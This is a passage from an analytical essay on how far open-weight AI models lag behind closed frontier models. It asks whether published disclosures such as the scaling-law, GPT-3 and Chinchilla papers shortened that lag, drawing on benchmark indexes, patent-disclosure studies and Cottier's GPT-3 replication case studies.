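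AISI also ran long, multi-step simulated attacks on whole networks. One, called The Last Ones, has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, by AISI's estimate. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. AISI gives this result less weight because it has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, which would make their lag look slightly too long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, citing outside data on general ability, had already reported that the lag narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

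*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, makes the boldest claim of a shrinking lag. It divides the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and uses different benchmarks for each. It argues that with each new era, open-weight models take half as long to catch up with the era's first closed model. In the first era, open-weight models did not match GPT-3.5 Turbo until Llama 3.1 405B came out in July 2024. In the second, they caught up with o1-preview 8.5 months after its release. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

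Three eras are very few for a trend, and Cloutier and colleagues chose the benchmarks partly by "personal taste and popularity". Their figure for the second era is also open to dispute, because they count o1-preview's lead as lasting until the May 2025 version of R1. *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of only 4.3 months between o1-preview and the original R1. If the second era's lag were 4.3 months instead of 8.5, the lag would have grown slightly between the second and third eras. Whether the lag has grown or shrunk therefore depends in part on how good the first R1 was, and tests give conflicting results on that.

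### Kimi K3 and later models

The debate intensified on 16 July 2026, when Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) contrasted the model with earlier estimates that China was six to twelve months behind. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks in its headline. The article drew on the report "China has caught up in frontier AI" by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

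Benchmark results supported this. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, then 37 days old, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, then 7 days old. It beat both in web-page coding tests. On the 35 benchmarks Moonshot reported, it beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. However, 24 of the 35 test vision or agent tasks, as scaling01 points out, and none tests long documents, cybersecurity, biology or chemistry.

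scaling01 calculated Kimi K3's lag on two indexes. It was between 1.2 and 1.6 months on the Artificial Analysis index, and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on the ECI. Epoch AI had not yet scored the model, so the second estimate uses scaling01's own ECI of 155.5, worked out from a small number of early results. Its 90% interval runs from 153.9 to 158.2. One of those results was on FrontierMath, where Kimi K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older. Cloutier and colleagues had a different reason to doubt that Kimi K3 had caught up. It scored higher than Claude Fable 5 on their combined benchmarks, but they still preferred Fable 5 for their daily work.

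Kimi K3 was clearly behind the best American models in hacking. On The Last Ones, UK AISI and CAISI found that it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. On ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never ran code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so in 20 cases on average. These results are preliminary, come from a small set of tests, and cover only hacking.

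Later estimates also cover single fields, and they put the lag at much more than a couple of weeks. In September 2026 Epoch AI reported a lag of about seven months on a test of visual reasoning, in which models look at photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The lag was that long even though the best score on the test had risen from 28% to 80% in ten months. In October, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind the closed frontier. This doesn't show that followers have lost ground since AISI's estimate of four to seven months, because the two organisations use different tests.

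### Models that leaders hold back

All of these estimates leave out models that leaders keep to themselves, so followers can look closer to the frontier than they are.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview illustrates this effect. Anthropic staff had been using a version since 24 February 2026, and the company launched it on 7 April as part of its Glasswing project. Epoch AI had no ECI score for it, but scaling01 estimates 161, compared with 160 for Claude Fable 5, which came out in June. Adding Mythos Preview to the record would not change Kimi K3's backward-looking lag, because GPT-5.3 Codex had reached Kimi K3's level in early February, before Mythos Preview was available even inside Anthropic.

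Including Mythos Preview would change the forward-looking lag. scaling01 extends the trend for Chinese models and predicts that they will reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch. The separate trends for Moonshot and Z.ai give a lag of a little under nine months. Both predictions assume that progress continues at its recent pace. The predicted lags are about twice as long as the backward-looking lag for the same index.

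Leaders also finish training a model well before they release it. The lag between the ends of training is the published lag plus the leader's delay before release, minus the follower's. Cloutier and colleagues say that GPT-4 finished training 218 days, or about seven months, before its release. Adding that to the 14-month lag behind GPT-4 gives about 21 months, minus the follower's own delay.

Changes in this delay could also distort the trend. Leaders now do more safety testing than their Chinese rivals, so some of the recent shortening might reflect the leaders' slower releases. Cloutier and colleagues reply that the delay was long in 2023 too. If Mythos finished training in mid-February 2026, Claude Fable 5 came out 114 days later, about half of GPT-4's delay. The published estimates would then understate how much the lag has shortened since 2023. But the February date is an assumption,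 and Claude Fable 5 is not the same model as Mythos. scaling01 believes that OpenAI and Anthropic were holding back stronger models in July 2026 because they were unsure what the law would let them release. If so, the real lag was longer than the published one.

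## What would show that a publication shortened the lag?

The effect of a disclosure is the lag followers had afterwards minus the lag they would have had at the same time without it. If, a year after a paper comes out, followers are eight months behind but would otherwise have been ten months behind, the paper shortened the lag by two months, an effect of −2 months.

Nobody can observe the lag that would have happened without the paper, which is the counterfactual. The obvious substitute is the lag before the paper came out, but that gives a different quantity:

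lag after − lag before = effect of the disclosure + drift

The drift is the change in the lag that would have happened without the paper. Suppose the lag falls from 12 months to 8 after publication. If it would have fallen to 10 without the paper, the paper shortened it by two months. If it would have risen to 15, the paper shortened it by seven months. If it would have fallen to 7, the paper lengthened it by one month. The before-and-after difference is four months in all three cases.

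Drift this large is plausible because followers buy more chips, new companies enter the field, and faster progress at the frontier shortens the lag in months even when followers get no closer in capability.

One way to specify the counterfactual is to write down a model of how followers progress. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, does this as part of a study of international agreements to pause AI development:

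follower's monthly progress = own research + δ × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The last term is diffusion, meaning knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Setting δ to zero gives the progress of a follower that learns nothing from the leader. In Gan's baseline, the follower starts six months behind, δ is about 0.106, and diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. That share comes from assumptions, not measurement. Gan chose δ and the strength of the follower's own research to reproduce two assumptions from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are that the follower is six months behind and that it would take 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. The diffusion term also covers all knowledge transfer from the leader, not just publication. Still, diffusion in the equation weakens as the follower catches up,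 which illustrates why one paper might help a distant follower more than a close one.

### Changes in the lag between releases

The daily lag grows between open-weight releases, so a graph of it looks like the teeth of a saw. Suppose one release brings the lag down to three months and the next comes four months later. By then the lag has grown to seven months, and the new model brings it back to three. If this cycle keeps repeating, followers are neither catching up nor falling behind.

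Now suppose a laboratory publishes a paper that has no effect at all, and somebody compares the average lag in the two months before it with the average in the two months after:

| When the paper comes out | Average lag before | Average lag after | Apparent change |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the day of an open-weight release | 6 months | 4 months | 2 months shorter |
| One month after a release | 5 months | 5 months | none |
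| Two months after a release | 4 months | 6 months | 2 months longer |

Averaging over a full four-month cycle on each side would always give five months. Real releases are irregular, so no window cancels the pattern exactly, but longer windows leave less of it in the average. Epoch AI's average from January to May 2026 covers almost five months, a period that may include only one or two important open-weight releases.

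yaroslavvb measures the lag only on release dates, which picks out the low points. In the example, this gives three months every time, so the sawtooth disappears. But it would also miss a real change. If followers started releasing a model every two months, each one bringing the lag down to three months, the daily average would fall from five months to four and the release-date series would stay at three.

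### From reading a paper to releasing a model

A follower that reads about a new method may have to raise money and obtain chips before using it. It then has to run experiments, train a model and test it. Ho allows about three months for the training run, and notes that MiniMax and Zhipu AI use much more compute for experiments than for their final training runs, so they still need trial and error, whatever they learn from the leaders.

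The delay varies a lot between companies. Ho has heard that Anthropic rebuilt reasoning models within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement of o1, though he can't confirm it. Other developers took months to release a reasoning model. If a follower releases a strong model a few weeks after a paper, the follower had almost certainly planned and trained most of that model already. But if we wait two years for the effect to appear, many other things could change the lag in that time.

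It's also unclear which date to measure from. Laboratories sometimes delay publishing their papers (Cottier estimates a four-month delay for GPT-3), and researchers gossip and change jobs in the meantime. If rivals hear about a result before it is published, part of its influence falls in the "before" period, and a before-and-after comparison will underestimate that influence.

Open-weight releases have a different timing problem, because they can reduce the measured lag before anyone has learned from them. DeepSeek-R1 reduced the open-weight lag on the day it came out because it was itself the best open-weight model on many tests. To find out whether R1 helped followers, researchers would have to exclude DeepSeek and measure the lag for other open-weight developers.

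### Leaders read the papers too

Suppose the frontier gains one point a month and a follower is six points behind, a lag of six months. The leader then discovers a method worth three points. If the leader keeps it secret, the gap grows to nine points and the lag eventually settles at nine months. If the leader publishes it and the follower uses it equally well, the gap returns to six points and the lag to six months. A before-and-after comparison would then show no change, even though the lag is three months shorter than it would have been if the method had stayed secret.

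Suppose instead that the method comes from a university, and neither company would have found it alone. Both gain three points and the lag again settles at six months, but the paper has had no lasting effect on it. We can't tell from the flat lag which of these two things happened. The backward-looking lag may also dip at first. If both companies adopt the method on the same day, the follower immediately reaches a level that the frontier had reached three months earlier. Its lag drops to three months, then returns to six within half a year, although the gap in points never changes.

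*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) separates the "access effect", in which a given level of performance takes less compute over time, from the "performance effect", in which a given amount of compute yields better performance. A published method that makes training more efficient has both effects. It lets a developer with a moderate budget reach a capability that only the biggest spender had before, but by then the biggest spender can train something better.

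Ho points out that if leaders and followers gain equally from a method, a tenfold difference in compute remains a tenfold difference. But Ho also argues that some innovations, including the Transformer (the architecture behind modern language models), save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. Publishing a method like that could lengthen the lag, because the developers with the most compute would benefit most.

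### Laboratories choose when to publish

A laboratory may time a paper according to the lag that the paper is supposed to affect. It might publish a finding once its lead is safe, or once it has moved on to something better. If it publishes when its lead is unusually long, the lag will probably shorten afterwards whether or not anyone reads the paper, because unusually long leads tend not to last. If it publishes because a better model is almost ready, followers may soon fall further behind.

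There is some evidence that the decision to disclose depends on a developer's lead, although developers tend to release model weights when their lead over open models is small rather than large. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) compared major language models on a widely used benchmark with a 100-point scale. For every 10 points by which a model beat the best existing open one, its developer was 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release its weights. This doesn't tell us when laboratories publish papers, but it's a good reason not to treat the date of a disclosure as random.

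Sometimes a leader discloses an advance by releasing the model that puts it further ahead. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on the WeirdML benchmark, o1-preview and the reasoning models that followed it far outperformed earlier closed models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The release of o1 showed rivals that reasoning models worked and raised the level they had to reach. DeepSeek-R1 came four months later, but we can't tell from that interval alone how long DeepSeek would have taken if OpenAI had kept o1 secret.

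### What the six disclosures released

The six main disclosures did not all include the same things, so comparing them could help show which kind of release matters. A "result" here means evidence that something works or that more compute will improve a model.

| Disclosure | Result | Method | Access to the model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, January 2020 | yes | yes: formulas and advice on model size | no | no |
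| GPT-3, May 2020 | yes | yes: architecture and training settings | yes, through a service opened later | no |
| Chinchilla, March 2022 | yes | yes: revised advice on size and data | no | no |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | yes | no | yes | no |
| o1, September 2024 | yes | outline only | yes | no |
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The most useful pairs of models differ in only one column. OpenAI published the method for GPT-3 but not for GPT-4, so if publishing methods helps followers, they should have matched GPT-3 sooner, other things being equal. But the two models came out almost three years apart, and the number of followers and their budgets changed a great deal in that time. GPT-3 and Chinchilla differ instead in whether outsiders could use the model.

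Chinchilla and GPT-4 came out only a year apart. DeepMind published Chinchilla's method but gave no access to the model, and OpenAI did the reverse with GPT-4. If followers sped up after one and not the other, that would be some evidence about whether a published method or access to a model helps more. o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are even closer in time, but R1 added both a full method and the weights, so comparing them can't separate the effects of the two. Kaplan and colleagues' paper and Chinchilla have the same entries in every column, so comparing them can show only whether similar papers had similar effects.

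All six released a result, so the record has no case that could isolate the value of just knowing that something is possible, which may be the most valuable thing a leader reveals.

If a disclosure takes up to a year to affect the models that followers release, the six events also provide only four separate periods, because the year after Kaplan and colleagues' paper includes GPT-3 and the year after o1 includes R1. If the lag were equally likely to rise or fall in each period, it would fall in all four by chance about 6% of the time. So even a fall in all four would narrowly miss the 5% standard that researchers often use, before allowing for any of the problems above.

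### Better tests

One check is to see whether the change in the lag after a real disclosure is unusual compared with the changes around placebo dates, when nobody published anything important. In the sawtooth example with two-month windows, a quarter of all possible dates would show a fall of at least one month, so a one-month fall after a real paper would be very weak evidence that the paper shortened the lag.

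Few placebo dates are available, because Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models starts in January 2023 and most months since then fall within a year of GPT-4, o1 or DeepSeek-R1. Placebo dates also can't separate the effect of a disclosure from the effect of something else that happened at the same time, such as a large improvement in the leading model.

A stronger design compares followers that could read the same paper but had different amounts of compute. Suppose that after a paper comes out, the lag falls from 12 months to 8 for a follower with plenty of chips, and from 18 to 17 for a follower with few. Subtracting one change from the other removes any drift that affected both equally and leaves three months, which is the paper's extra benefit to a developer with the compute to use it. The subtraction also removes any benefit that both followers received, so the paper's total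 effect could be larger.

This comparison only works if the two lags would have changed by the same amount without the paper. Researchers can check whether the lags moved together before it was published, but a company with plenty of chips is often also buying new ones faster, so its lag might have fallen further anyway.

Researchers can also look for traces of a published method in followers' models. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended more data per parameter than Kaplan and colleagues did, so the ratio of data to parameters in later models is a clue to whose advice the developers took. A sudden change in that ratio soon after publication, among developers with no other obvious source, would be good evidence that they used the paper. It wouldn't show how much time they saved, because they might have discovered the same thing on their own a few months later.

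Habibi looked for broader evidence by linking records of AI papers to activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Research-related activity among people working on language models rose significantly after Meta released the first LLaMA. This suggests that open weights lead to more research, but leaders can use that research too, so the increase doesn't establish that followers narrowed the gap.

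A controlled experiment would avoid most of these problems. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025) proposes one in which comparable development tasks start from the same model, but only some have access to published scripts and evaluation tools. The difference in cost between the two groups would measure how much those materials save. This is practical for adapting an existing model, but nobody is likely to pay to train several frontier models to measure how much a paper helped.

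### Evidence from patents

Economists have had more success with patents, because laws and administrative decisions have sometimes changed who could read about an invention, and when, for reasons largely unrelated to the invention.

*The Hidden Costs of Securing Innovation* (Gross, 2022) examines secrecy orders in the Second World War. From July 1940, the US Patent Office could forbid inventors to disclose anything that might harm national defence, and it did so for more than 11,000 patent applications. It lifted most of the orders in November 1945, so an invention from 1940 could stay secret for five years, but one from early 1945 for less than one. After comparing secret patents with ordinary patents of the same type and year, Gross found that, among firms that were not contractors in the government's wartime research programme, secret patents filed in 1945 were nearly 15% more likely to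 be cited by later patents than those filed in 1940.

Officials chose the more important inventions for secrecy, and these ended up with more than one and a half times as many citations as typical patents, so comparing secret patents with others would have wrongly made secrecy look beneficial. Gross also avoided comparing each firm's patenting before and after its first secrecy order. A firm receives an order only after it files an application, and firms tend to file in bursts, so its patenting would look unusually high around that date whether or not the order had any effect. AI disclosures have a similar problem, since a laboratory usually has a breakthrough to publish only when its research is going well.

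Gross had two good placebo tests, and neither showed this pattern. One used citations to thousands of other applications that officials had reviewed for secrecy and decided not to keep secret. The other used firms' citations of their own secret patents, where secrecy should have no effect because the firms already knew what was in them. The effect of longer secrecy appeared mainly in patents filed three or four years later and then faded. If AI publications work the same way, they may make some catching up happen sooner without permanently changing the lag.

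Furman, Nagler and Watzinger (2021), in *Disclosure and Subsequent Innovation*, studied how easier access to patents affected later patenting. Before the internet, anyone who wanted to search the full collection of US patents had to go to the Patent Office's headquarters or a designated library. The Patent Office expanded this system from 20 libraries in 1975 to at least one in every state by 1997. Furman and colleagues compared patenting near each new patent library with patenting near similar libraries that held other government documents. Patenting within 15 miles rose by between 8% and 20%, with a preferred estimate of 18%, and the effect was much weaker beyond 50 miles.

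Libraries had to apply to join, so some may have applied because they expected local invention to grow, but patenting near the two groups of libraries was similar before the openings. The increase came mainly from patents containing words that were new to the area but already in use elsewhere in the country, as one would expect if inventors were learning from what they read. In the 2018 working-paper version, Furman and colleagues also found that the boost disappeared once the internet arrived and people no longer needed the libraries.

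A change in US patent law provided a larger test. Before the change, applicants could keep an application secret until the Patent Office granted the patent, which took about three and a half years on average in 2000. For applications filed from 29 November 2000, the office generally had to publish after 18 months. *Patent Publication and Innovation* (Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu, 2022) compared 316,563 US applications with applications for the same inventions in Europe, where the 18-month rule already applied. After the change, the US patents received 14.7% more citations over ten years, and the average wait for follow-on citations fell by 25% to 29%.

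The comparison assumes that American inventors didn't learn everything from the European publication straight away. If they learned some of it then, the estimate is too low. Hegde and colleagues found a larger effect when they used Japanese twins, which fewer American inventors could read. In the published version, they estimated that the law brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half on average, down from two years in the working paper. *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* studied the same law in the biomedical industry and found that companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner.

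These studies are good evidence that disclosure sometimes speeds up the people who read it. But they count citations, patents and licences, not whether a follower got closer to a leader. They also relied on differences in when inventors got information or when inventions became public. AI papers usually reach every follower on the same day, and the laboratory picks the day. An equivalent test for AI would need something like a law that applied only to models trained after a certain date and made developers publish their training methods after a fixed time. Researchers could then compare how quickly followers matched models from just before and just after that date.

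## Did followers catch up faster after the scaling-law and GPT-3 papers of 2020?

The two papers probably helped Google and DeepMind match GPT-3 some months sooner than they otherwise would have. They did much less for developers who couldn't afford to train a model of that size. Both conclusions rest mainly on Ben Cottier's case studies, because no series of lag measurements goes back before 2020.

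### What OpenAI disclosed

Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws in January 2020, four months before the GPT-3 paper. All ten also co-wrote the GPT-3 paper, and Cottier's best guess is that GPT-3 had finished training by October 2019. So rivals who read about the scaling laws in January were probably learning of a result that OpenAI had already used.

The scaling law for compute was the most useful one for a rival planning a large training run. Its exponent of 0.050 means that a hundred times the compute should lower the loss by about 21%. Kaplan and colleagues advised developers to spend most of any extra compute on a larger model and to stop training well before the model stopped improving. "Big models may be more important than big data," they wrote. They also found that a model's shape hardly matters. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with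 48 narrower layers. A follower who believed this could skip much of the search for a good design and spend the money on a larger model.

But the largest model in these experiments had 1.5 billion parameters, and Kaplan and colleagues warned that the law had to break down eventually, by their rough estimate at or before about a trillion parameters. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, extended the trend by another two orders of magnitude of compute, using a model with 175 billion parameters, and found that it still held with at most a slight departure.

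"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also gives most of the design details needed to copy the model. GPT-3 has 96 layers and 175 billion parameters. OpenAI trained it on 300 billion tokens, in batches of 3.2 million, with a learning rate of 0.00006. At six operations per parameter per token, the training took about 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered version of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The paper lists the same settings for seven smaller versions. OpenAI did not release the weights or the software it used to spread the training over many chips.

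GPT-3's results gave rivals a reason to use this information. The model could often do a new task after seeing a few examples in the prompt, with no further training. It scored 86% on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, up from a previous best of 68%. Other researchers had recently argued from the same test that ever more hardware and data was "not the path forward", because doubling the size of a model had gained only 1.5%. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), a report on a GPT-3 workshop, says participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from scaling up.

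### How long followers took

Cottier spent about 500 hours on his study for Rethink Priorities, working mostly from public sources. He also interviewed or emailed about 30 people, roughly 17 of whom had worked on large language models. He called a model GPT-3-like if it predicts text one token at a time, uses all its parameters for every token and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train, about a third of GPT-3's total. Seven of the nine models he studied, including GPT-3 itself, met this definition.

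He gives two main waiting times. DeepMind produced a better model, Gopher, 7 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Meta released a model about as good, OPT-175B, after 23 months. These figures aren't directly comparable. The 7 months run to the end of Gopher's training in December 2020, but DeepMind didn't publish anything about Gopher for another year. The 23 months run to OPT-175B's release. The waits look rather different when both ends of the interval are the same kind of event:

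| Follower | Counted from | Counted to | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | end of training, December 2020 | 7 months |
| Gopher | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | Gopher paper, December 2021 | 18 to 19 months |
| Gopher | end of GPT-3's training, about October 2019 | end of training, December 2020 | about 14 months |
| OPT-175B | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | release, May 2022 | 23 months |
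| OPT-175B | end of GPT-3's training, about October 2019 | end of training, about January 2022 | about 27 months |

Much of the difference comes from the companies' decisions about when to publish. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed the GPT-3 paper by four months and DeepMind delayed Gopher's by nine, beyond the three months or so it takes to test a finished model and write the paper. Both companies seem to have waited partly to postpone wide access to a powerful model. If DeepMind had published as soon as it could, its public lag would have been nine or ten months instead of 18 or 19.

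The figure for OPT-175B understates Meta's lag. The model's accuracy averaged about 2% below GPT-3's across 14 benchmarks, which barely met Cottier's standard for "equally good". In January 2023 he added a note that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse than GPT-3 overall. Researchers also had to apply for the weights. As of 15 November 2022, Cottier was 90% confident that no model uncontroversially better than GPT-3 was free for anyone to download. If he was right, such a model took more than 29 months to appear.

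It's hard to say whether any of these waits was short, because there is no earlier lag to compare them with. The closest comparison is GPT-2, GPT-3's 2019 predecessor. Graduate students at Brown University replicated GPT-2, but Cottier found no academic group that had built a GPT-3-like model by itself in the two years after the GPT-3 paper. GPT-3 took roughly a hundred times as much compute as GPT-2, so the difference probably has more to do with cost than with what OpenAI published. It is therefore only weak evidence that followers slowed down after 2020.

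### Would Google and DeepMind have scaled up anyway?

If Google and DeepMind lacked mainly the insight that scaling would be worthwhile, as Cottier believes, they must already have had the means to build a model like GPT-3. There is good evidence that Google did. In January 2020 it announced Meena, a chatbot that took about 1.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train, a third of GPT-3's total, so Google could probably have afforded to train GPT-3 as well.

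The evidence about the missing insight is mixed and comes from a few conversations. Geoffrey Irving, the last author of the Gopher paper, told Cottier that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, but that DeepMind had started to scale up language models soon after he joined from OpenAI in October 2019, months before either paper came out. He didn't specify whether the push came from inside knowledge of GPT-3, from the paper or from the excitement that followed it. Iulia Turc, a former Google engineer, said Google clearly had the resources to build such a model before OpenAI did, though she wasn't sure it would have been a priority. She found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory guessed that GPT-3 had pushed other laboratories towards large models about a year sooner than they would have gone otherwise.

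Cottier's own best guess is that knowing about GPT-3 sped up both companies by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18. He started by asking when experts would have expected a training run as large as GPT-3's, and he combined three answers:

- Average growth in training compute pointed to June 2022, 25 months after the GPT-3 paper.
- The largest runs often used about ten times as much compute as the average trend, and allowing for this pointed to July 2020, 2 months after the paper.
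- The safety researcher's remark suggested 12 months.

He gave these answers weights of 30%, 50% and 20%:

0.3 × 25 + 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 12 ≈ 11 months

He then used his judgement to lower the result to six months, because Turc hadn't been surprised and because leading developers had been taking more interest in language models since 2018. The result depends heavily on the weights given to each trend. Using only the average trend would give 25 months, and using only the trend for the largest runs would give two.

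If the six-month estimate is right, DeepMind would have finished training Gopher around June 2021 without GPT-3's example. Across Cottier's interval, the date could be anywhere from January 2021 to June 2022.

Cottier also estimates that without OpenAI's papers, another developer would have needed six months to find GPT-3's capabilities or the scaling laws. He takes that number directly from his estimate of how much GPT-3 sped up Google and DeepMind, so it isn't independent support.

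Part of Cottier's evidence that nobody else was close to GPT-3 is that no other developer announced a similar model for a year. The first was HyperCLOVA, from the South Korean company Naver, in May 2021. Since a year is long enough to build such a model from scratch, he infers that these projects probably started after the GPT-3 paper. But another company could have had a similar model in early 2020 without announcing it. Cottier thought this unlikely, since such a company would probably have published an improved version within six months, and none did. His argument is weaker because DeepMind finished Gopher, a better model than GPT-3, a year before announcing it.

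There is also some evidence that other researchers would have found much of the scaling-law formula within months without OpenAI. Kaplan and colleagues cite earlier work that had found power laws relating performance to the amount of data. They add that another paper, which made similar predictions about model size and data, appeared after they had finished their own. It's less clear that a formula alone would have persuaded a company to spend millions of dollars.

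Nobody produced a model comparable to GPT-3 in the four months between OpenAI's two papers, when rivals could read the scaling laws but had not seen GPT-3. This doesn't tell us much about how seriously they took the laws, because they had little time to respond. Cottier thinks four months was just about enough for a developer with experience of GPT-2-sized models, with two months to prepare, one to train, and one to evaluate the model and publish. That estimate is optimistic, since Meta later needed about four months just to get from a trained OPT-175B to a published paper.

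### Why other developers took longer

EleutherAI is the clearest case of a follower that had the information but not the hardware. It wanted to replicate GPT-3, and it reused the published settings because it lacked the compute to search for its own. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, let EleutherAI use its chips for free. After more than a year of work, EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The model took about a sixth of the compute to train and performed significantly worse than GPT-3.

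Even with more chips, the team might have lacked the necessary skills. Sid Black, one of the project's lead contributors, put the chance that it had them at 40% to 50%, and Cottier thought even this was too high. At the GPT-3 workshop, one participant compared models of this size to particle accelerator experiments, which need many people with different kinds of expertise.

A bigger budget can make up for some lack of skill. Cottier's study for Rethink Priorities estimates that a developer with only $2 million to spend on compute would have needed the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories to replicate GPT-3, because it could hardly afford a failed run. With about $10 million, it could have made more mistakes, and a team of about four people with a combined two years of full-time experience training large models would have been enough. Cottier estimates that compute for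 an average project of this kind costs 16 times as much as salaries, with a 90% interval of 3 to 81.

The cost of training a model like GPT-3 fell quickly after 2020, for reasons that had little to do with OpenAI's papers. Cottier estimates that the final training run cost $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for Meta's OPT-175B. Meta used Nvidia's A100 chips, which can be up to six times as efficient for this work as the V100s that OpenAI had used. A developer with a fixed budget could therefore have afforded to train a similar model around 2022, even if its rivals had published nothing new in the meantime. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly credit the effect of this fall in cost to the papers.

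Meta seems not to have been trying to build such a model for most of the 23 months between the GPT-3 paper and OPT-175B's release. By Cottier's figures, the OPT-175B project took 78 days, including 33 days of training. Counting back from the release, it started in about October 2021, some 17 months after the GPT-3 paper. Cost doesn't explain the delay, since a company of Meta's size could presumably have paid for such a model earlier.

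Other developers could have copied GPT-3 before OPT-175B but decided not to. Cottier lists nine earlier GPT-3-like models, including HyperCLOVA, Gopher and Google's PaLM, and none of them seems to have been an attempt at replication. Their developers made larger models, worked in other languages or tried new methods. Cottier suggests they did this because new results get more attention and are easier to publish. None of them made the weights widely available. So the 23-month lag measures how long it took until a capable developer wanted to copy GPT-3 and share the copy, which could be much longer than it took until one was able to.

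Meta's OPT team complained that restricted access to large models had made it harder for researchers to understand them. Meta seems to have built a model that researchers could download partly because OpenAI refused to release GPT-3's weights, so it would be odd to count the replication simply as an effect of what OpenAI had disclosed.

### Publicity and technical detail

Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's capabilities as the most important thing that sped up the models he studied, ahead of donated compute and open-source tools. His separate estimates point the same way:

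| What followers had or lacked | Follower | Estimated effect | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of GPT-3 | Google and DeepMind | 6 months saved | 1 to 18 months |
| GPT-3's published settings | anyone replicating GPT-3 | 8% of compute saved | 1% to 20% |
| GPT-3's published settings | EleutherAI | 1 month saved | 0 to 3 months |
| No public training code for such a model | EleutherAI | 2 months lost | 1 to 6 months |
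| No public training code for such a model | Meta | 2 weeks lost | 1 to 6 weeks |
| No large public dataset, or code to prepare one | EleutherAI | 4 weeks lost | 1 to 10 weeks |

All of these estimates are rough. Elsewhere in the study, Cottier says the settings saved EleutherAI two weeks, not a month. He also describes the database behind the case studies as incomplete and warns that its sources aren't necessarily the most reliable ones available. The intervals around the estimates of six months for publicity and a month or two for technical details overlap, so the true figures could be about the same.

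The estimates also apply to different developers, so it is risky to conclude that publicity generally matters more than detail. Two weeks is a trivial delay for Meta, which had let 17 months pass before starting. Two months was a more serious delay for EleutherAI, but it would not have reached GPT-3's level in that time anyway. Google and DeepMind needed neither the settings nor the code, but a hint that the work was worthwhile could save them months because they were ready to act on it.

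Smaller followers got much of their technical help from organizations other than OpenAI. Nvidia published Megatron-LM, its software for training very large models, in September 2019, and later added a detailed account of how to spread training over thousands of chips. EleutherAI, Meta and BigScience all built on Megatron-LM. Nvidia sells the chips that such models run on, so it had a commercial reason to help. EleutherAI published a dataset, the Pile, and Meta used part of it to train OPT-175B. If OpenAI had withheld GPT-3's settings, followers would have lost only one of several sources of advice.

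The timing of public interest in GPT-3 also suggests that demonstrations caught people's attention more than the paper did. OpenAI published the full technical details in May 2020, but it deliberately wrote a dull paper and skipped its usual blog post. Cottier, drawing on research by Toby Shevlane, reports that Google searches for GPT-3 stayed at 1% or 2% of their eventual peak for about six weeks. They peaked in the week of 19 July, after early users of OpenAI's paid service had begun to post demonstrations on Twitter, such as GPT-3 writing working computer code.

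This shows what excited the public, but researchers at Google and DeepMind read papers and could learn about GPT-3 without Twitter. Cottier couldn't determine whether they responded to inside knowledge, the paper or the excitement, and he is very uncertain whether the excitement changed any particular laboratory's plans. The paper's graph showing that the scaling law still held at 175 billion parameters was also both a technical result and an advertisement for building a larger model.

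The case suggests only that, for a rival that already had the compute and staff, learning that GPT-3 worked was probably worth more than learning how OpenAI had built it. The fact that it worked was also harder to keep secret. OpenAI could have left the settings out of the paper, and Google and DeepMind would have lost little. But OpenAI wanted to sell access to GPT-3, and anyone with access could see what the model could do.

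## Did the lag shrink after the Chinchilla paper, and grow when GPT-4's details were withheld?

Developers of open-weight models roughly matched Chinchilla 11 months after DeepMind described it, but took about 16 months to match GPT-4. The longer lag probably has more to do with compute than secrecy, since GPT-4 used about 36 times as much compute as Chinchilla. But it is also consistent with secrecy slowing followers down, because DeepMind published its method and OpenAI didn't.

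### What the Chinchilla paper found

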